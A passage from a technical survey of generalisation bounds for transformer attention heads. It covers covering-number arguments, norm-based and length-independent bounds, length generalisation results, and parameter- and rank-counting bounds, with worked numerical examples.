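The vector ŵ may be longer than B_W, but Edelman and colleagues require the members of a cover to belong to the class. Replacing each ŵ by a nearby member of the class at most doubles the error, and correcting for that multiplies the bound by 4. With B_W = B_X = 1 and ε = 0.1, the log-covering number is then at most 8,570 for a billion points and 11,330 for a trillion, an increase of about a third. The theorem that Edelman and colleagues quote from Zhang has the same form, with 36 in place of 4.

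### From one row to a matrix: Maurey's argument

Covering an attention head requires covering maps of the form z ↦ Wz, where each row of the matrix W is one linear function. The value map has this form, since it sends a token z to W_Vᵀz, which has one entry for each column of W_V. The scores reduce to the same form, because replacing W_QK with Ŵ_QK changes the score x_τᵀW_QK z by at most the length of x_τ times the length of (W_QK − Ŵ_QK)z.

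Suppose row j has length v_j and the cover approximates it with error ε_j. The error of the whole output is the square root of the sum of the ε_j², and the cost of covering row j is proportional to v_j²/ε_j². Equal errors for all d rows would give a total cost of d·Σ_j v_j²/ε². It is cheaper to let longer rows have larger errors. If ε_j² is proportional to v_j, the total cost is

(Σ_j v_j)²/ε².

This is the square of the sum of the row lengths, which is why the bound for attention contains (2,1)-norms. For a matrix with 768 rows, only one of them non-zero, the proportional split gives a value 768 times smaller than the equal split. When all rows have the same length, the two splits give the same value.

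The proportional split depends on the row lengths, which differ from matrix to matrix. Edelman and colleagues therefore first use Maurey's argument to cover the list of row lengths v = (v_1, …, v_d). The entries of v are nonnegative and sum to at most B_W.

1. Treat v_j/B_W as the probability of drawing the number j. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the rest is the probability of drawing nothing.
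2. Make k independent draws.
3. Estimate v_j by B_W times the fraction of draws that gave j.

The estimate equals v on average, and its expected squared distance from v is at most B_W²/k, because averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k. At least one sequence of k draws must give a squared distance no larger than this expectation, so every v has an estimate within B_W/√k of it. The cover is the set of all estimates that k draws can produce, and it has at most (d + 1)^k members. Setting k = B_W²/ε_1² gives accuracy ε_1, so the logarithm of the cover's size is at most (B_W²/ε_1²)·log(d + 1), up to rounding k to a whole number.

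With B_W = 1, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 100 draws. For d = 1,000, Maurey's argument then bounds the log covering number by about 690, while the grid-style count d·log(3/ε) gives 3,400. For d = 1,000,000, the bounds are about 1,380 and 3.4 million. Maurey's argument gives a much smaller bound because a long list of non-negative numbers with a small sum cannot have many large entries, so a few draws are enough to pick out the large ones.

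The rest is bookkeeping. Given W, pick the nearest list of row lengths from this cover and rescale each row of W to its new length without changing its direction. This moves the output by at most B_X ε_1. Then cover the rescaled rows one by one with the proportional split. The result is Lemma 4.6: for N points of length at most B_X and matrices whose row lengths add up to at most B_W,

log N(ε) ≲ (B_X B_W)²/ε² · log(dN),

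where ≲ means that constants and some smaller logarithms are missing. The logarithm of N comes from the covers of the rows, and the logarithm of d comes from Maurey's argument. In an attention head N = mT, so the length of the sequences enters the bound as log T.

### Dividing the error between scores and values

Both covers in Theorem 4.2 now have a cost of the form "constant divided by the square of the accuracy". With a share α of the error for the scores, the total is

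A/α² + B/(1 − α)²,

where A and B are the costs of covering the scores and the values if each could use the whole error. The derivative with respect to α is zero when A/α³ = B/(1 − α)³, which gives α = A^(1/3) / (A^(1/3) + B^(1/3)). Putting this back, the total is

(A^(1/3) + B^(1/3))³.

If A = B = 1, the best split is equal, with a total of 8. If A = 1,000 and B = 1, the best split gives the scores 10/11 of the error, with a total of 1,331, whereas an equal split gives a total of 4,004.

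A and B are themselves squares of products of norms, so their cube roots are 2/3 powers of those products. This gives Corollary 4.5, the bound for a single transformer head:

log N(heads; ε) ≲ (L_σ B_X)² · ( S_V^(2/3) + (S_QK B_V)^(2/3) )³ / ε² · log(mT).

Here S_V bounds the sum of the column lengths of W_V, and S_QK bounds the sum of the row lengths of W_QK. These sums are (2,1)-norms. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

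The omitted factors are constants and logarithms of the other quantities, including d. W_V appears with two norms because it affects the bound in two ways. The sum of its column lengths determines the size of its own cover. Its spectral norm limits the length of the value vectors, and therefore how much an error in an attention score can change the head's output.

The proof assumes that x_τ has length at most 1. If its length can be up to B_X, like that of the other tokens, an error in W_QK has a larger effect on the scores, and the product S_QK B_V in the formula should become S_QK B_V B_X². The main text has no factor of B_X there, and the appendix has a single factor. All three versions agree when B_X = 1.

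The 2/3 powers look odd, but they make little difference in practice. By the result that a log-covering number of C/ε² gives a gap of order √(C/m), the bound on the gap contains the square root of the expression above. For any two positive numbers a and b, (a^(2/3) + b^(2/3))^(3/2) lies between a + b and 1.42(a + b). So the bound on the generalisation gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

L_σ B_X (S_V + S_QK B_V) · √(log(mT)/m).

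In the first version of the paper, from October 2021, Edelman and colleagues limited the length of the longest row or column (a (2,∞)-norm) instead of the sum of the lengths, and their bound on the log-covering number had a factor of d². The version published at ICML 2022 has the form given above, and in its acknowledgements they thank Nati Srebro for questions about removing the dimension factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new bound is never larger than the old one, because a sum of d lengths is at most d times the largest. The two bounds are equal for the identity matrix, and the new one is d² times smaller for a matrix with a single non-zero column.

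### A toy head with all norms equal to 1

Set L_σ, B_X, B_V, S_V and S_QK to 1, read the prediction off the output with a fixed vector of length 1, and drop all constants. Then C = 8·log(mT), and the gap is about √(8·log(mT)/m):

| Number of sequences m | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.114 | 0.136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

With a million sequences, making each one a thousand times longer raises the bound by about 15%, and about 35% more sequences would offset the increase.

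The sizes in the table are far too optimistic because they leave out large constants. The 36 in the theorem quoted from Zhang contributes a factor of 6, its square root. Dudley's integral contributes 12 in the version Kakade gives, and the step from Rademacher complexity to the gap contributes 4. These three factors alone increase 0.013 to 3.7, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Replacing 36 with the constant 4 from the correction procedure gives 1.2, which is still vacuous. The table shows how the bound grows with T and m, but not its actual value.

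The toy head is also very weak, in that it computes something close to a plain average of its input. All of its scores lie between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the attention weight of another. With 1,000 tokens, the largest weight any token can get is about 0.7%.

For one token to get half of the attention, its score must exceed at least one of the others by at least log(T − 1). Scores of tokens with norm 1 differ by at most twice the norm of W_QK, so S_QK must be at least log(T − 1)/2. This is about 3.5 for a thousand tokens and 6.9 for a million. Putting these values into the bound, with m = 1,000,000 and everything else as before, gives 0.027 for T = 1,000 and 0.052 for T = 1,000,000. The bound now grows by a factor of 1.9, which is still small compared with the thousandfold increase in input length. But the factor log T in the corollary understates this growth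 if the head has to keep picking out single tokens as inputs get longer.

The dependence on width is much more serious. If W_V and W_QK are both identity matrices with d = 768, S_V and S_QK are both 768. For a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 9.9 even without the constants, and it falls below 1 only at about 120 million sequences.

### Several heads, residual connections and positions

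A transformer layer usually runs H heads in parallel, and Edelman and colleagues analyse the sum of their outputs. The heads' errors add up, and the optimisation that split the error between scores and values now splits it between the H heads. If the bound on the log-covering number is C for each head, it is (H·C^(1/3))³ = H³C for the sum. With twelve heads, as in BERT-base, this bound is 1,728 times as large as for one head, and the bound on the generalisation gap is about 42 times as large.

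Real transformers concatenate the heads' outputs before the last matrix W_C, instead of adding them. The errors of different heads are then in different coordinates, so the squared errors add. The same optimisation gives a factor of H² instead of H³ in the log covering number, so the bound on the gap is 12 times as large for twelve heads as for one.

A residual connection does not change the covering bound for a single head, because the input token it adds to the output cancels in the difference between two heads. In a stack of layers, however, errors from an earlier layer also reach the next one through the added token. Edelman and colleagues account for this by adding at most 1 to each layer's input Lipschitz constant, which changes their covering bounds only by a constant factor provided B_V is not too small.

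Positional embeddings are vectors that the model adds to the tokens to mark their place in the sequence. Fixed embeddings only increase the bound on token length from B_X to B_X + B_P, where B_P is the length of the longest embedding. If the embeddings are trained, the model learns a separate vector for every position, and the cover has to include these vectors too. With 512 positions and d = 768, there are 393,216 additional parameters. Covering the vectors to an accuracy of 0.1, when each has length at most 1, adds about 1.3 million to the log-covering number, an amount proportional to T. Edelman and colleagues note that the dependence on T could become linear in this case. BERT and the first GPT models trained their positional embeddings, so the logarithmic bound for a head with fixed embeddings does not directly apply to them.

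## Bounds that do not grow with the length of the input

The log(mT) in the bound of Edelman and colleagues arises because their proof needs covers that are accurate at each of the mT tokens in the sample. The head's matrices W_QK and W_V have d² + dk entries regardless of T, so the log T may be an artefact of the proof. Some dependence on T is unavoidable if the weights can be arbitrarily large, but Trauger and Tewari showed how to remove it when the weights are bounded.

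### Three dimensions and unlimited weights

The pseudo-dimension measures the capacity of a class of real-valued functions. It is the largest n for which there are inputs X_1, …, X_n and thresholds r_1, …, r_n such that, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to mark the inputs "high" or "low", some function in the class exceeds r_i at X_i exactly when X_i is marked "high". A learner that has seen the marks of half of these inputs cannot infer the marks of the other half, because the class still contains a function for every combination of them.

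For the functions x ↦ w·x in d dimensions, the pseudo-dimension is d, the number of parameters, however large w is. In general, the two numbers can differ greatly. The class of functions x ↦ sin(wx) has one parameter but infinite pseudo-dimension, because a large w makes the sine oscillate fast enough to fit any pattern on suitably chosen inputs.

Attention heads have a milder version of this problem. Proposition 4.4 of Edelman and colleagues states that a head with d = 3 and unlimited weights has a pseudo-dimension of at least ⌊log T⌋. Their proof uses inputs of bounded size and query weights of order T². One construction of this kind places the tokens evenly around a circle, with token t at the angle θ_t = 2πt/T:

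x_t = (cos θ_t, sin θ_t, b_t), where b_t is 0 or 1.

If the head scores the tokens against a fixed context vector, choosing W_QK amounts to choosing a query vector. We take the query B·(cos θ_s, sin θ_s, 0) for some token s. Token t then gets the score B·cos(θ_t − θ_s), which is largest at t = s. With B = T²/4 and T of at least 8, token s scores nearly 5 higher than its neighbours and receives about 98% of the attention. If W_V selects the third coordinate, the output is close to b_s.

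Now take T = 8 and three inputs whose third coordinates spell out the token numbers in binary:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_t in input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b_t in input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b_t in input 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The head makes input 1 high, input 2 low and input 3 high by attending to token 5, whose column is 1, 0, 1. Every pattern appears in some column, so the three inputs satisfy the definition with thresholds of 1/2. The same construction works for n inputs whenever T is at least 2ⁿ, so the pseudo-dimension is at least ⌊log₂ T⌋.

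For a million tokens that is only 19, far smaller than any real training set, and reaching it requires weights of about 2.5 × 10¹¹. The result matters in principle because it rules out any bound on the pseudo-dimension that depends on the width d alone. It does not rule out a parameter-counting bound with the weight norms inside a logarithm, since log(T²/4) grows like log T.

### Covering every possible input

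If B is fixed, the head can distinguish only about 2√B positions on the circle. The construction then works for 4 inputs at B = 100 and 7 at B = 10,000, and longer sequences do not increase these numbers. This suggests that a bound for heads with limited weights should not need to depend on the sequence length T.

Trauger and Tewari get such a bound by changing where the cover has to be accurate. The size of a cover that works at every vector of length up to B_X does not depend on the number of tokens in the sample. Their Lemma 3.6 builds one for matrices W with k rows and d columns whose (1,1)-norm is at most S. List all dk entries of W as one long vector and apply Maurey's argument, drawing entries at random with probability proportional to their absolute values and keeping their signs. After S²B_X²/ε² draws, some outcome Ŵ lies within ε/B_X of W in Frobenius norm. For every x of length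 at most B_X,

‖Wx − Ŵx‖ ≤ ‖W − Ŵ‖_F · ‖x‖ ≤ ε.

Each draw has at most 2dk + 1 possible results (an entry, a sign, or nothing), so

log N(ε) ≤ (S²B_X²/ε²) · log(2dk + 1).

With S = B_X = 1, ε = 0.1 and a 768 × 768 matrix, the right-hand side is about 1,398, regardless of the number of points.

Lemma 3.2 does the same for inputs with a bounded 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Any x whose 1-norm is at most B_x is a weighted average of the 2d vectors ±B_x e_i. The error (W − Ŵ)x is the same weighted average of the errors at those vectors, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them. A cover that is accurate at the d points B_x e_1, …, B_x e_d is therefore accurate at every allowed input. For any N of at least d, covering any N allowed inputs needs no larger a cover than covering these d points.

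Trauger and Tewari can then take the older result, Lemma 4.6 of Edelman and colleagues, and apply it to d points in place of mT. They can also cover the columns of W one at a time, which gives a third bound:

| Lemma | Limit on each input | Limit on W | Log-covering number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1-norm at most B_x | 1-norm of every column at most S | (d·S²B_x²/ε²) · log(2k + 1) |
| 3.4 | 1-norm at most B_x | (2,1)-norm at most S | of order (S²B_x²/ε²) · log(dk) |
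| 3.6 | Euclidean length at most B_x | (1,1)-norm at most S | (S²B_x²/ε²) · log(2dk + 1) |

### Removing all the matrices but one

A layer whose output is a single number has four sets of weights: W_QK, W_V, W_C and the final vector w. Edelman and colleagues cover all of them, while Trauger and Tewari work directly with the Rademacher complexity and cover only W_QK. Trauger and Tewari use the fact that v·u is at most the 1-norm of v times the largest absolute entry of u. The layer's output on sequence i is denoted y_i, and the random signs are denoted ξ_i.

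1. The sum Σ_i ξ_i w·y_i equals w·(Σ_i ξ_i y_i). If w has a 1-norm of at most b_w, this is at most b_w times the largest absolute entry of Σ_i ξ_i y_i. The supremum over all vectors w has become a maximum over d coordinates and two signs.
2. Each coordinate of y_i is itself the product of a column of W_C with a vector. The same inequality replaces W_C by a factor b_C, the largest 1-norm of any of its columns.
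3. A contraction inequality due to Ledoux and Talagrand removes the activation function at the price of a factor L_σ, and a factor of 2 for the signs.
4. The inequality from step 1 then removes W_V and leaves a factor b_V, defined like b_C.

What remains is one coordinate of the attention-weighted average of the raw tokens, and the only matrix left in it is W_QK. By the softmax inequality from Lemma 4.3, a cover of W_QK with accuracy ε/(2B_X²) gives this average to within ε. The 2d choices of coordinate and sign add only log(2d) to the log-covering number. Dudley's integral then gives Corollary 4.1.1. If the (1,1)-norm of W_QK is at most S, the Rademacher complexity of the layer is at most of order

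b_w b_C b_V L_σ · [ (B_X³ α/√m) · (1 + log(√m/(B_X² α))) + B_X √(log(2d)/m) ], with α = S·√(2 log(2d² + 1)).

The formula contains neither T nor the inner dimension k, and it scales better with the number of heads. When heads have separate weights, the largest value of their sum is the sum of their largest values, so the bound for H heads is H times the bound for one. Summing twelve heads therefore multiplies the bound by 12, compared with about 42 for the covering argument.

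The layer can also predict words. In BERT's training, the model sees a sentence with a word hidden and must guess it from a vocabulary of K words. Trauger and Tewari treat the hidden position like the [CLS] position and get a bound about √K times their bound for a one-number output. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 word pieces, which makes the factor roughly 173, so vocabulary size increases this bound far more than sentence length increased the bounds that depend on it.

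### What the shorter formula costs

Replacing log(dmT) with log(2d² + 1) tightens the gap bound only a little by itself. For d = 768 and a million sequences of a thousand tokens each, log(dmT) is 27 and log(2d² + 1) is 14. Ignoring constants, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 1.4.

The drawback is that replacing the (2,1)-norm with the (1,1)-norm can loosen the bound. The two norms are equal for a diagonal matrix, so the change has no effect there. For a 768 × 768 matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the (1,1)-norm is about 22 times as large as the (2,1)-norm, and the bound on the gap grows in proportion to the norm. Lemma 3.4 keeps the (2,1)-norm but measures the inputs in the 1-norm, which can be as large as √768, or about 28, for a token of Euclidean length 1.

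Lemma 3.3 has a factor of d outside the logarithm, but Trauger and Tewari point out that its norm is much smaller because it takes the largest column instead of the sum over all columns. For the identity matrix with d = 768, the factor in front of 1/ε² is 5,635 in Lemma 3.3 and about 8.2 million in Lemma 3.6, if the relevant input norm is 1 in both. But for a token of Euclidean length 1 whose entries are all the same size, the 1-norm in Lemma 3.3 raises its factor 768-fold to 4.3 million, about half that of Lemma 3.6.

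Peeling reduces W_V's contribution to the bound. If W_V is the identity matrix, it contributes 768 to the older bound, through the sum of its column lengths, but only b_V = 1 to this one.

For one layer with one output position, the larger norms can be avoided. The score error of token t is x_τᵀ(W_QK − Ŵ_QK)x_t, which is at most B_X times the length of (W_QK − Ŵ_QK)ᵀx_τ. That vector depends on the sequence only through x_τ, so the cover of W_QK has to be accurate at only m points, one per sequence. Once Ŵ_QK is chosen from its cover, the value term in Lemma 4.3 is the error of W_V on one averaged token per sequence, so the cover of W_V also has to be accurate at only m points. Lemma 4.6 with m points instead of mT then gives log(dm), with Euclidean lengths for the tokens and (2,1)-norms for the matrices. The original log T comes from requiring accuracy at every token when accuracy on their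 average is enough. In a stack of layers, though, every position of a lower layer feeds the next one, so x_τ again takes mT values and a cover of the whole ball is useful.

The new upper bounds do not contradict Proposition 4.4, because the heads in its proof have very large weights. For a million tokens on the circle, S is at least 2.5 × 10¹¹, and Corollary 4.1.1 gives a useful guarantee, meaning a bound below 1, only for more than 10²³ sequences.

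### How T comes back

A bound whose formula does not contain T can still grow with T if the quantities in the formula do. Trained position embeddings are the clearest example, because their cover grows in proportion to T and a cover of W_QK on the whole ball does not shrink it.

With fixed embeddings, the head must distinguish T positions. In the circle construction, neighbouring positions lie close together, so the weights must grow like T² to separate them. In more dimensions, the positions can be farther apart. If each position gets a random vector with entries ±1/√d, then d = 222 is enough for a million positions to have pairwise inner products of at most 1/2, and d = 111 is enough for a thousand. The required d grows like log T, which is the embedding dimension Edelman and colleagues use to construct heads that select s given positions out of T. Their query weights have a norm of order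 log(Ts). Some logarithmic growth in the weights is unavoidable, since a token's score must exceed the others by about log T for it to receive half of the attention.

Corollary 4.1.1 contains d only inside a logarithm, but its bound can still grow with T when the width is log T. Suppose a head selects one position using these random codes, with a fixed [CLS] vector that has a single non-zero entry. Its query vector has a Euclidean length of order log T, spread over d entries of equal size, so its 1-norm is larger by a factor of √d, which is of order √(log T). The (1,1)-norm of W_QK is therefore of order (log T)^(3/2). In the older bound, the norm contributes log T for the same head and the covering contributes √(log(mT)), so the product is also of order (log T)^(3/2) once T is large compared with m. Giving each position its own coordinate would leave the query vector with only one non-zero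 entry, but then d = T and the log(2d² + 1) in α becomes about 2 log T, with the same result. For heads that can select any single position, the bound in Corollary 4.1.1 therefore still depends on log T, through the norm in the first construction and through α in the second.

The bound can also grow with input length if token vectors have larger norms in longer sequences. The corollary contains B_X³, so a 10% increase in token norm raises the bound by a third. Castin and colleagues suspected that normalised token vectors in GPT-2 grow with sequence length, which would raise the bound in this way.

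All of this growth is slow. If a head doesn't need to single out one token in a long sequence, its weights can stay fixed and the bound is independent of the input length T.

### Longer sequences than in training

Every bound so far assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, including their lengths, so a bound that is independent of sequence length does not guarantee that a model trained on short sequences will work on long ones. Trauger and Tewari prove that training and testing on sequences of 10,000 tokens need not produce a larger generalisation gap than training and testing on sequences of 100. Training on 100 and testing on 10,000 is a different problem, called length generalisation. The class may contain two functions that agree on every sequence of up to 100 tokens but disagree on longer ones, and no amount of training data from the short sequences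 can distinguish them.

In a 2021 experiment, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit additions could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits could handle 60, and beyond a certain point more data made little difference. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and studies how long training sequences must be for a learner to generalise to longer ones. It assumes an idealised learner that sees all strings up to some length N, correctly labelled, fits them perfectly, and knows an upper limit on the size of the target function's description. The length complexity is the smallest N that guarantees the learner gives the right answer on strings of every length.

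Yang and colleagues describe the functions in C-RASP, a small formal language whose statements compare counts, such as "so far there have been at least as many a's as b's". Its programs match transformers that keep a fixed number of bits outside attention and a number of bits that grows with log T inside it. Chen, Ma and Li had shown in 2025 that the necessary length N has a computable upper limit for programs of depth one, and for depth two under extra restrictions. Yang and colleagues proved that **no computable function of program size limits N for general programs of depth two or more**, and therefore none does for the corresponding transformers.

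The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. No such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues translate a system of equations into a C-RASP program. The number of times each letter occurs in a string stands for the value of one unknown, and the program accepts the string only if those values solve the equations. The program accepts some string exactly when a solution exists. If one could compute a sufficient length N, one could decide whether the equations have a solution by comparing the program, on all strings up to length N, with a program that accepts nothing.

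This negative result is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and a particular task may need only short examples. For majority, which is deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, the training strings need a length quadratic in the largest constant allowed in a depth-one program. The negative result also no longer holds if attention has fixed precision as well. Yang and colleagues found that a length exponential in the size of the program is then sufficient, and that some programs require it. However, fixed-precision transformers are less expressive and cannot compute majority.

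Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study the fixed-precision case and ask how many strings are necessary as well as how long they must be. The target function is a transformer (the "teacher"), and the learner picks another transformer (the "student") that fits all the training data. Neither has positional encodings, and each token attends only to earlier ones. A finite-state machine that reads the string letter by letter, and never returns to a state it has left, can track whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. Let C be an upper limit on the number of state changes in any run. If some string leads to a disagreement, deleting the letters that did not change the state leaves a string of at most C letters that also leads to one. Two such transformers that agree on every string up to length C therefore agree on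 all strings.

Real training sets contain only some of the strings. Suppose that the training set has N strings, drawn uniformly from all strings of length at most K over an alphabet of s letters. Henry and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of strings on which student and teacher differ is at most

ρ B_δ / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C) and ρ = s/(s − 1),

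and this holds for test strings up to any length M ≥ K. The term B_δ grows with the number of parameters and with log(1/δ). Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, and a(K) is a lower limit on the chance that a random string of length K drives the machine into a state it can never leave. Shorter runs contain less information about what happens later.

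For two letters and C = 10, the formula gives the following requirements. The last two columns are in units of ρB_δ/ε, where ε is the error one is willing to accept:

| Training length K | a(K) | Strings required | Tokens required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

Increasing the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings required by a factor of 600 and the number of tokens by a factor of 300. Beyond a length of about 25, the total number of tokens required rises again. In general, the best length is near s·C, and when the length is close to C, the number of strings required is of order s^C. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks whose expected error on long inputs is at least proportional to 1/(N·a(K)), so the trade-off is not only due to a weakness in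 the proof.

They tested the prediction by training ordinary 32-bit transformers with the Adam optimiser on three kinds of task: counting alternating blocks of letters, checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and listing which letters have followed the current one. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, and tested on strings up to five times as long as the training strings. Training on a few long strings often worked better than training on many short ones with the same total number of tokens. Tasks that need a larger teacher required longer strings and more of them, while the size of the student made relatively little difference.

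One of the two formulas for C contains the number of representable values raised to the power D_h + 1, where D_h is the dimension of a head. With 256 values and D_h = 64, this power exceeds 10¹⁵⁶. The other formula avoids it and, for a two-letter alphabet, grows only like the square of the depth, but it grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. Both formulas also contain a constant that depends on the precision. Henry and colleagues therefore present their results as rates and do not give realistic thresholds for particular models. To imitate positional information, they add heads that see only the last W tokens. In a student with L layers, this multiplies the first formula for C by WL + 1 and reduces the chance of progress per letter from 1/s to 1/s^(WL+1).

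## Bounds that count parameters or rank, and faster rates

The covers in the last two sections approximate a matrix in a number of steps that grows with the size of the weights, which is why weight norms appear as factors in the bounds. A simpler way to cover attention heads is to put a grid on the weights themselves, as in the example x ↦ wx. A parameter-perturbation bound then guarantees that nearby settings of the weights give nearby functions.

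### A grid on the weights

Collect all p parameters of a network in one vector θ of length at most B. Suppose that for every allowed input X

|f_θ(X) − f_θ'(X)| ≤ K · ‖θ − θ'‖.

To cover the functions to accuracy ε, we need a set of grid points such that every θ has one within r = ε/K. Keep adding points to the ball of radius B, each more than r away from all the others, until no further point fits. Every θ is then within r of some point, since otherwise there would be room for one more. The balls of radius r/2 around the points don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius B + r/2. Comparing volumes in p dimensions shows that there are at most (1 + 2B/r)^p points, which is at most (3B/r)^p when r ≤ B. Therefore

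log N(ε) ≤ p · log(3BK/ε).

This cover is accurate on every allowed input, including those outside the sample, so the random signs and Dudley's integral are unnecessary. The elementary argument for a finite cover applies directly. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the prediction, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ 2ε + √( (p·log(3BK/ε) + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

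Suppose an attention head has d = k = 768, tokens of length at most 1, spectral norms of at most 1 for W_QK and W_V, and a fixed vector of length 1 that reads off the prediction. By Lemma 4.3 with the sharp softmax constant, the output moves by at most the change in W_QK plus the change in W_V, so K = √2. The head has 1,179,648 parameters, and B is about 39. At ε = 0.01 the log-covering number is about 11.5 million, and the bound falls below 1 at about 6 million sequences, whatever their length. For the same matrices, the norm-based bound of Edelman and colleagues needed about 120 million sequences of 1,000 tokens, even with its constants left out.

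K has little effect on the number of sequences needed. If K were a million times larger, the head would need about 2.4 times as many. The transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained on 2.8 billion tokens had 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ for changes to the input. If its Lipschitz constant for changes to the parameters were just as large, log K would be 608, and the grid bound would fall below 1 at around 44 billion sequences. That is far more data than the model was trained on, but a bound proportional to K would need 10⁵²⁸ sequences.

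### The bound of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of this kind for transformers in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*. (Tong Zhang, whose linear covers appeared earlier, is not one of them.) A token that carries its own positional encoding can be moved within the sequence without losing information, so they treat the tokens as exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They describe attention as inferring a hidden "concept" that the tokens share.

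The generalisation theorem assumes independent training sequences, tokens of limited length and weight matrices of limited norm, but not exchangeability. For one head, the bound is of order D²/√m, where D is the largest of the token, query and output dimensions. The token length and the weight norms appear only inside logarithms. For H heads and L layers, the bound is of order D²·√H·L^(3/2)/√m, up to logarithms. The sequence length T is absent because the number of entries in the weight matrices does not depend on it. As with the earlier bounds, this holds only for fixed positional encodings.

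The factor D² is larger than a parameter count suggests. One head has on the order of D² parameters, so the grid argument gives a factor of D, the square root of that number, in front of 1/√m. Part of the difference may arise because the theorem covers vector outputs. At D = 768, D²/√m is below 1 only when m exceeds about 350 billion sequences.

Trauger and Tewari object that such bounds become vacuous when a model has many more parameters than training examples. For BERT-base, with 110 million parameters and 5,000 labelled sentences, √(p/m) is about 148, even without the logarithm. Their point about small weights also holds: halving both matrices in the 768-wide head reduces the norm-based bound by more than 60%, but the square-root term of the grid bound by only about 5%. However, the (2,1)-norms in that head can reach 768, which is large enough to make the parameter-counting bound tighter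 than the norm-based one.

### Counting rank instead of entries

A matrix of low rank has fewer free parameters than entries. Truong (2024), in *On Rank-Dependent Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers*, used this to tighten the cover of W_QK. A d × k matrix W of rank r has a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have r orthonormal columns each and Σ contains the r singular values. After subtracting the constraints that keep the columns orthonormal, the three factors together have

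r(d + k − r)

free numbers. Truong puts a grid on each factor and shows that the errors add up to less than the allowed total. If W has spectral norm at most B_W and the inputs have length at most B_X, this gives

log N(ε) ≤ r(d + k − r) · log(C·B_X·B_W/ε)

for a universal constant C. If every W maps into the same known r-dimensional space, r·d numbers are enough.

The first version of the paper claimed a much stronger bound, a log-covering number of order r·log(1/ε) with no factor of d. That bound is false. For r = 1 and a fixed column space, the functions are x ↦ w·x, and the claimed cover has only 200 members at ε = 0.01. If d = 768 and the inputs are the 768 standard unit vectors, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ weight vectors whose entries are all ±1/√768. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.072 on some input, so no function is within 0.01 of both, and a cover needs at least 2⁷⁶⁸ members.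 The proof covered the possible outputs for a single input, so the representative chosen for a function could change from one input to the next. The later version, which has the formulas above, corrects this.

For real transformers, the corrected count is almost the same as counting parameters unless the rank is well below the head dimension. In BERT-base, each head has k = 64, so W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ has rank at most 64 without any special assumption. The formula gives 94,208 free numbers, which is far fewer than the 589,824 entries in W_QK but only 4,096 fewer than the 98,304 entries in W_Q and W_K together. That difference of 4,096 = 64² comes from changes to W_Q and W_K that leave their product the same.

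Truong acknowledges that trained matrices typically have full rank and suggests using an effective rank instead. If we keep only the r largest singular values of W, the output Wx changes by at most B_X·σ_(r+1), where σ_(r+1) is the largest singular value dropped. When the singular values decay quickly, a small r gives a good approximation, but Truong does not claim that they decay quickly in every trained transformer.

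The same matrix class can have both a norm-based cover and a rank-based one, and we can use whichever is smaller at each scale. The table shows the logarithms of the covering numbers for a 768 × 768 matrix, with all norms equal to 1 and C = 3:

| ε | Norm-based, log(dk)/ε² | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,329 | 41,600 | 320,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.01 | 133,000 | 69,700 | 537,000 | 3.4 million |
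| 0.001 | 13.3 million | 97,900 | 754,000 | 4.7 million |

The norm-based cover is smaller at coarse scales, and the counting-based cover is smaller at fine scales. The logarithm of the norm-based cover's size is C/ε², so using that cover alone in Dudley's integral leaves a factor of log m in the bound on the generalisation gap. Truong's bound uses both covers. At fine scales, the logarithm of the counting-based cover's size grows only as log(1/ε), whose square root has a finite integral down to zero, so the combined bound is of order 1/√m without the log m.

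The improvement appears only with enough data. The old argument cuts the integral off at a scale of about √(log(dk)/m), and the counting bound can help only if it is already the smaller of the two bounds at that scale. This requires about 600,000 sequences for rank 64 and about 4.4 million for full rank. These numbers are close to the log-covering numbers, so a model with many more parameters than examples gains nothing.

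### Excess risk and the offset term

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√m or more slowly. The generalisation gap cannot shrink faster in general, because even the training loss of one fixed function fluctuates around its expected loss by an amount of order 1/√m. The excess risk can shrink faster. It is the expected loss of the trained function minus the smallest expected loss of any function in a reference class.

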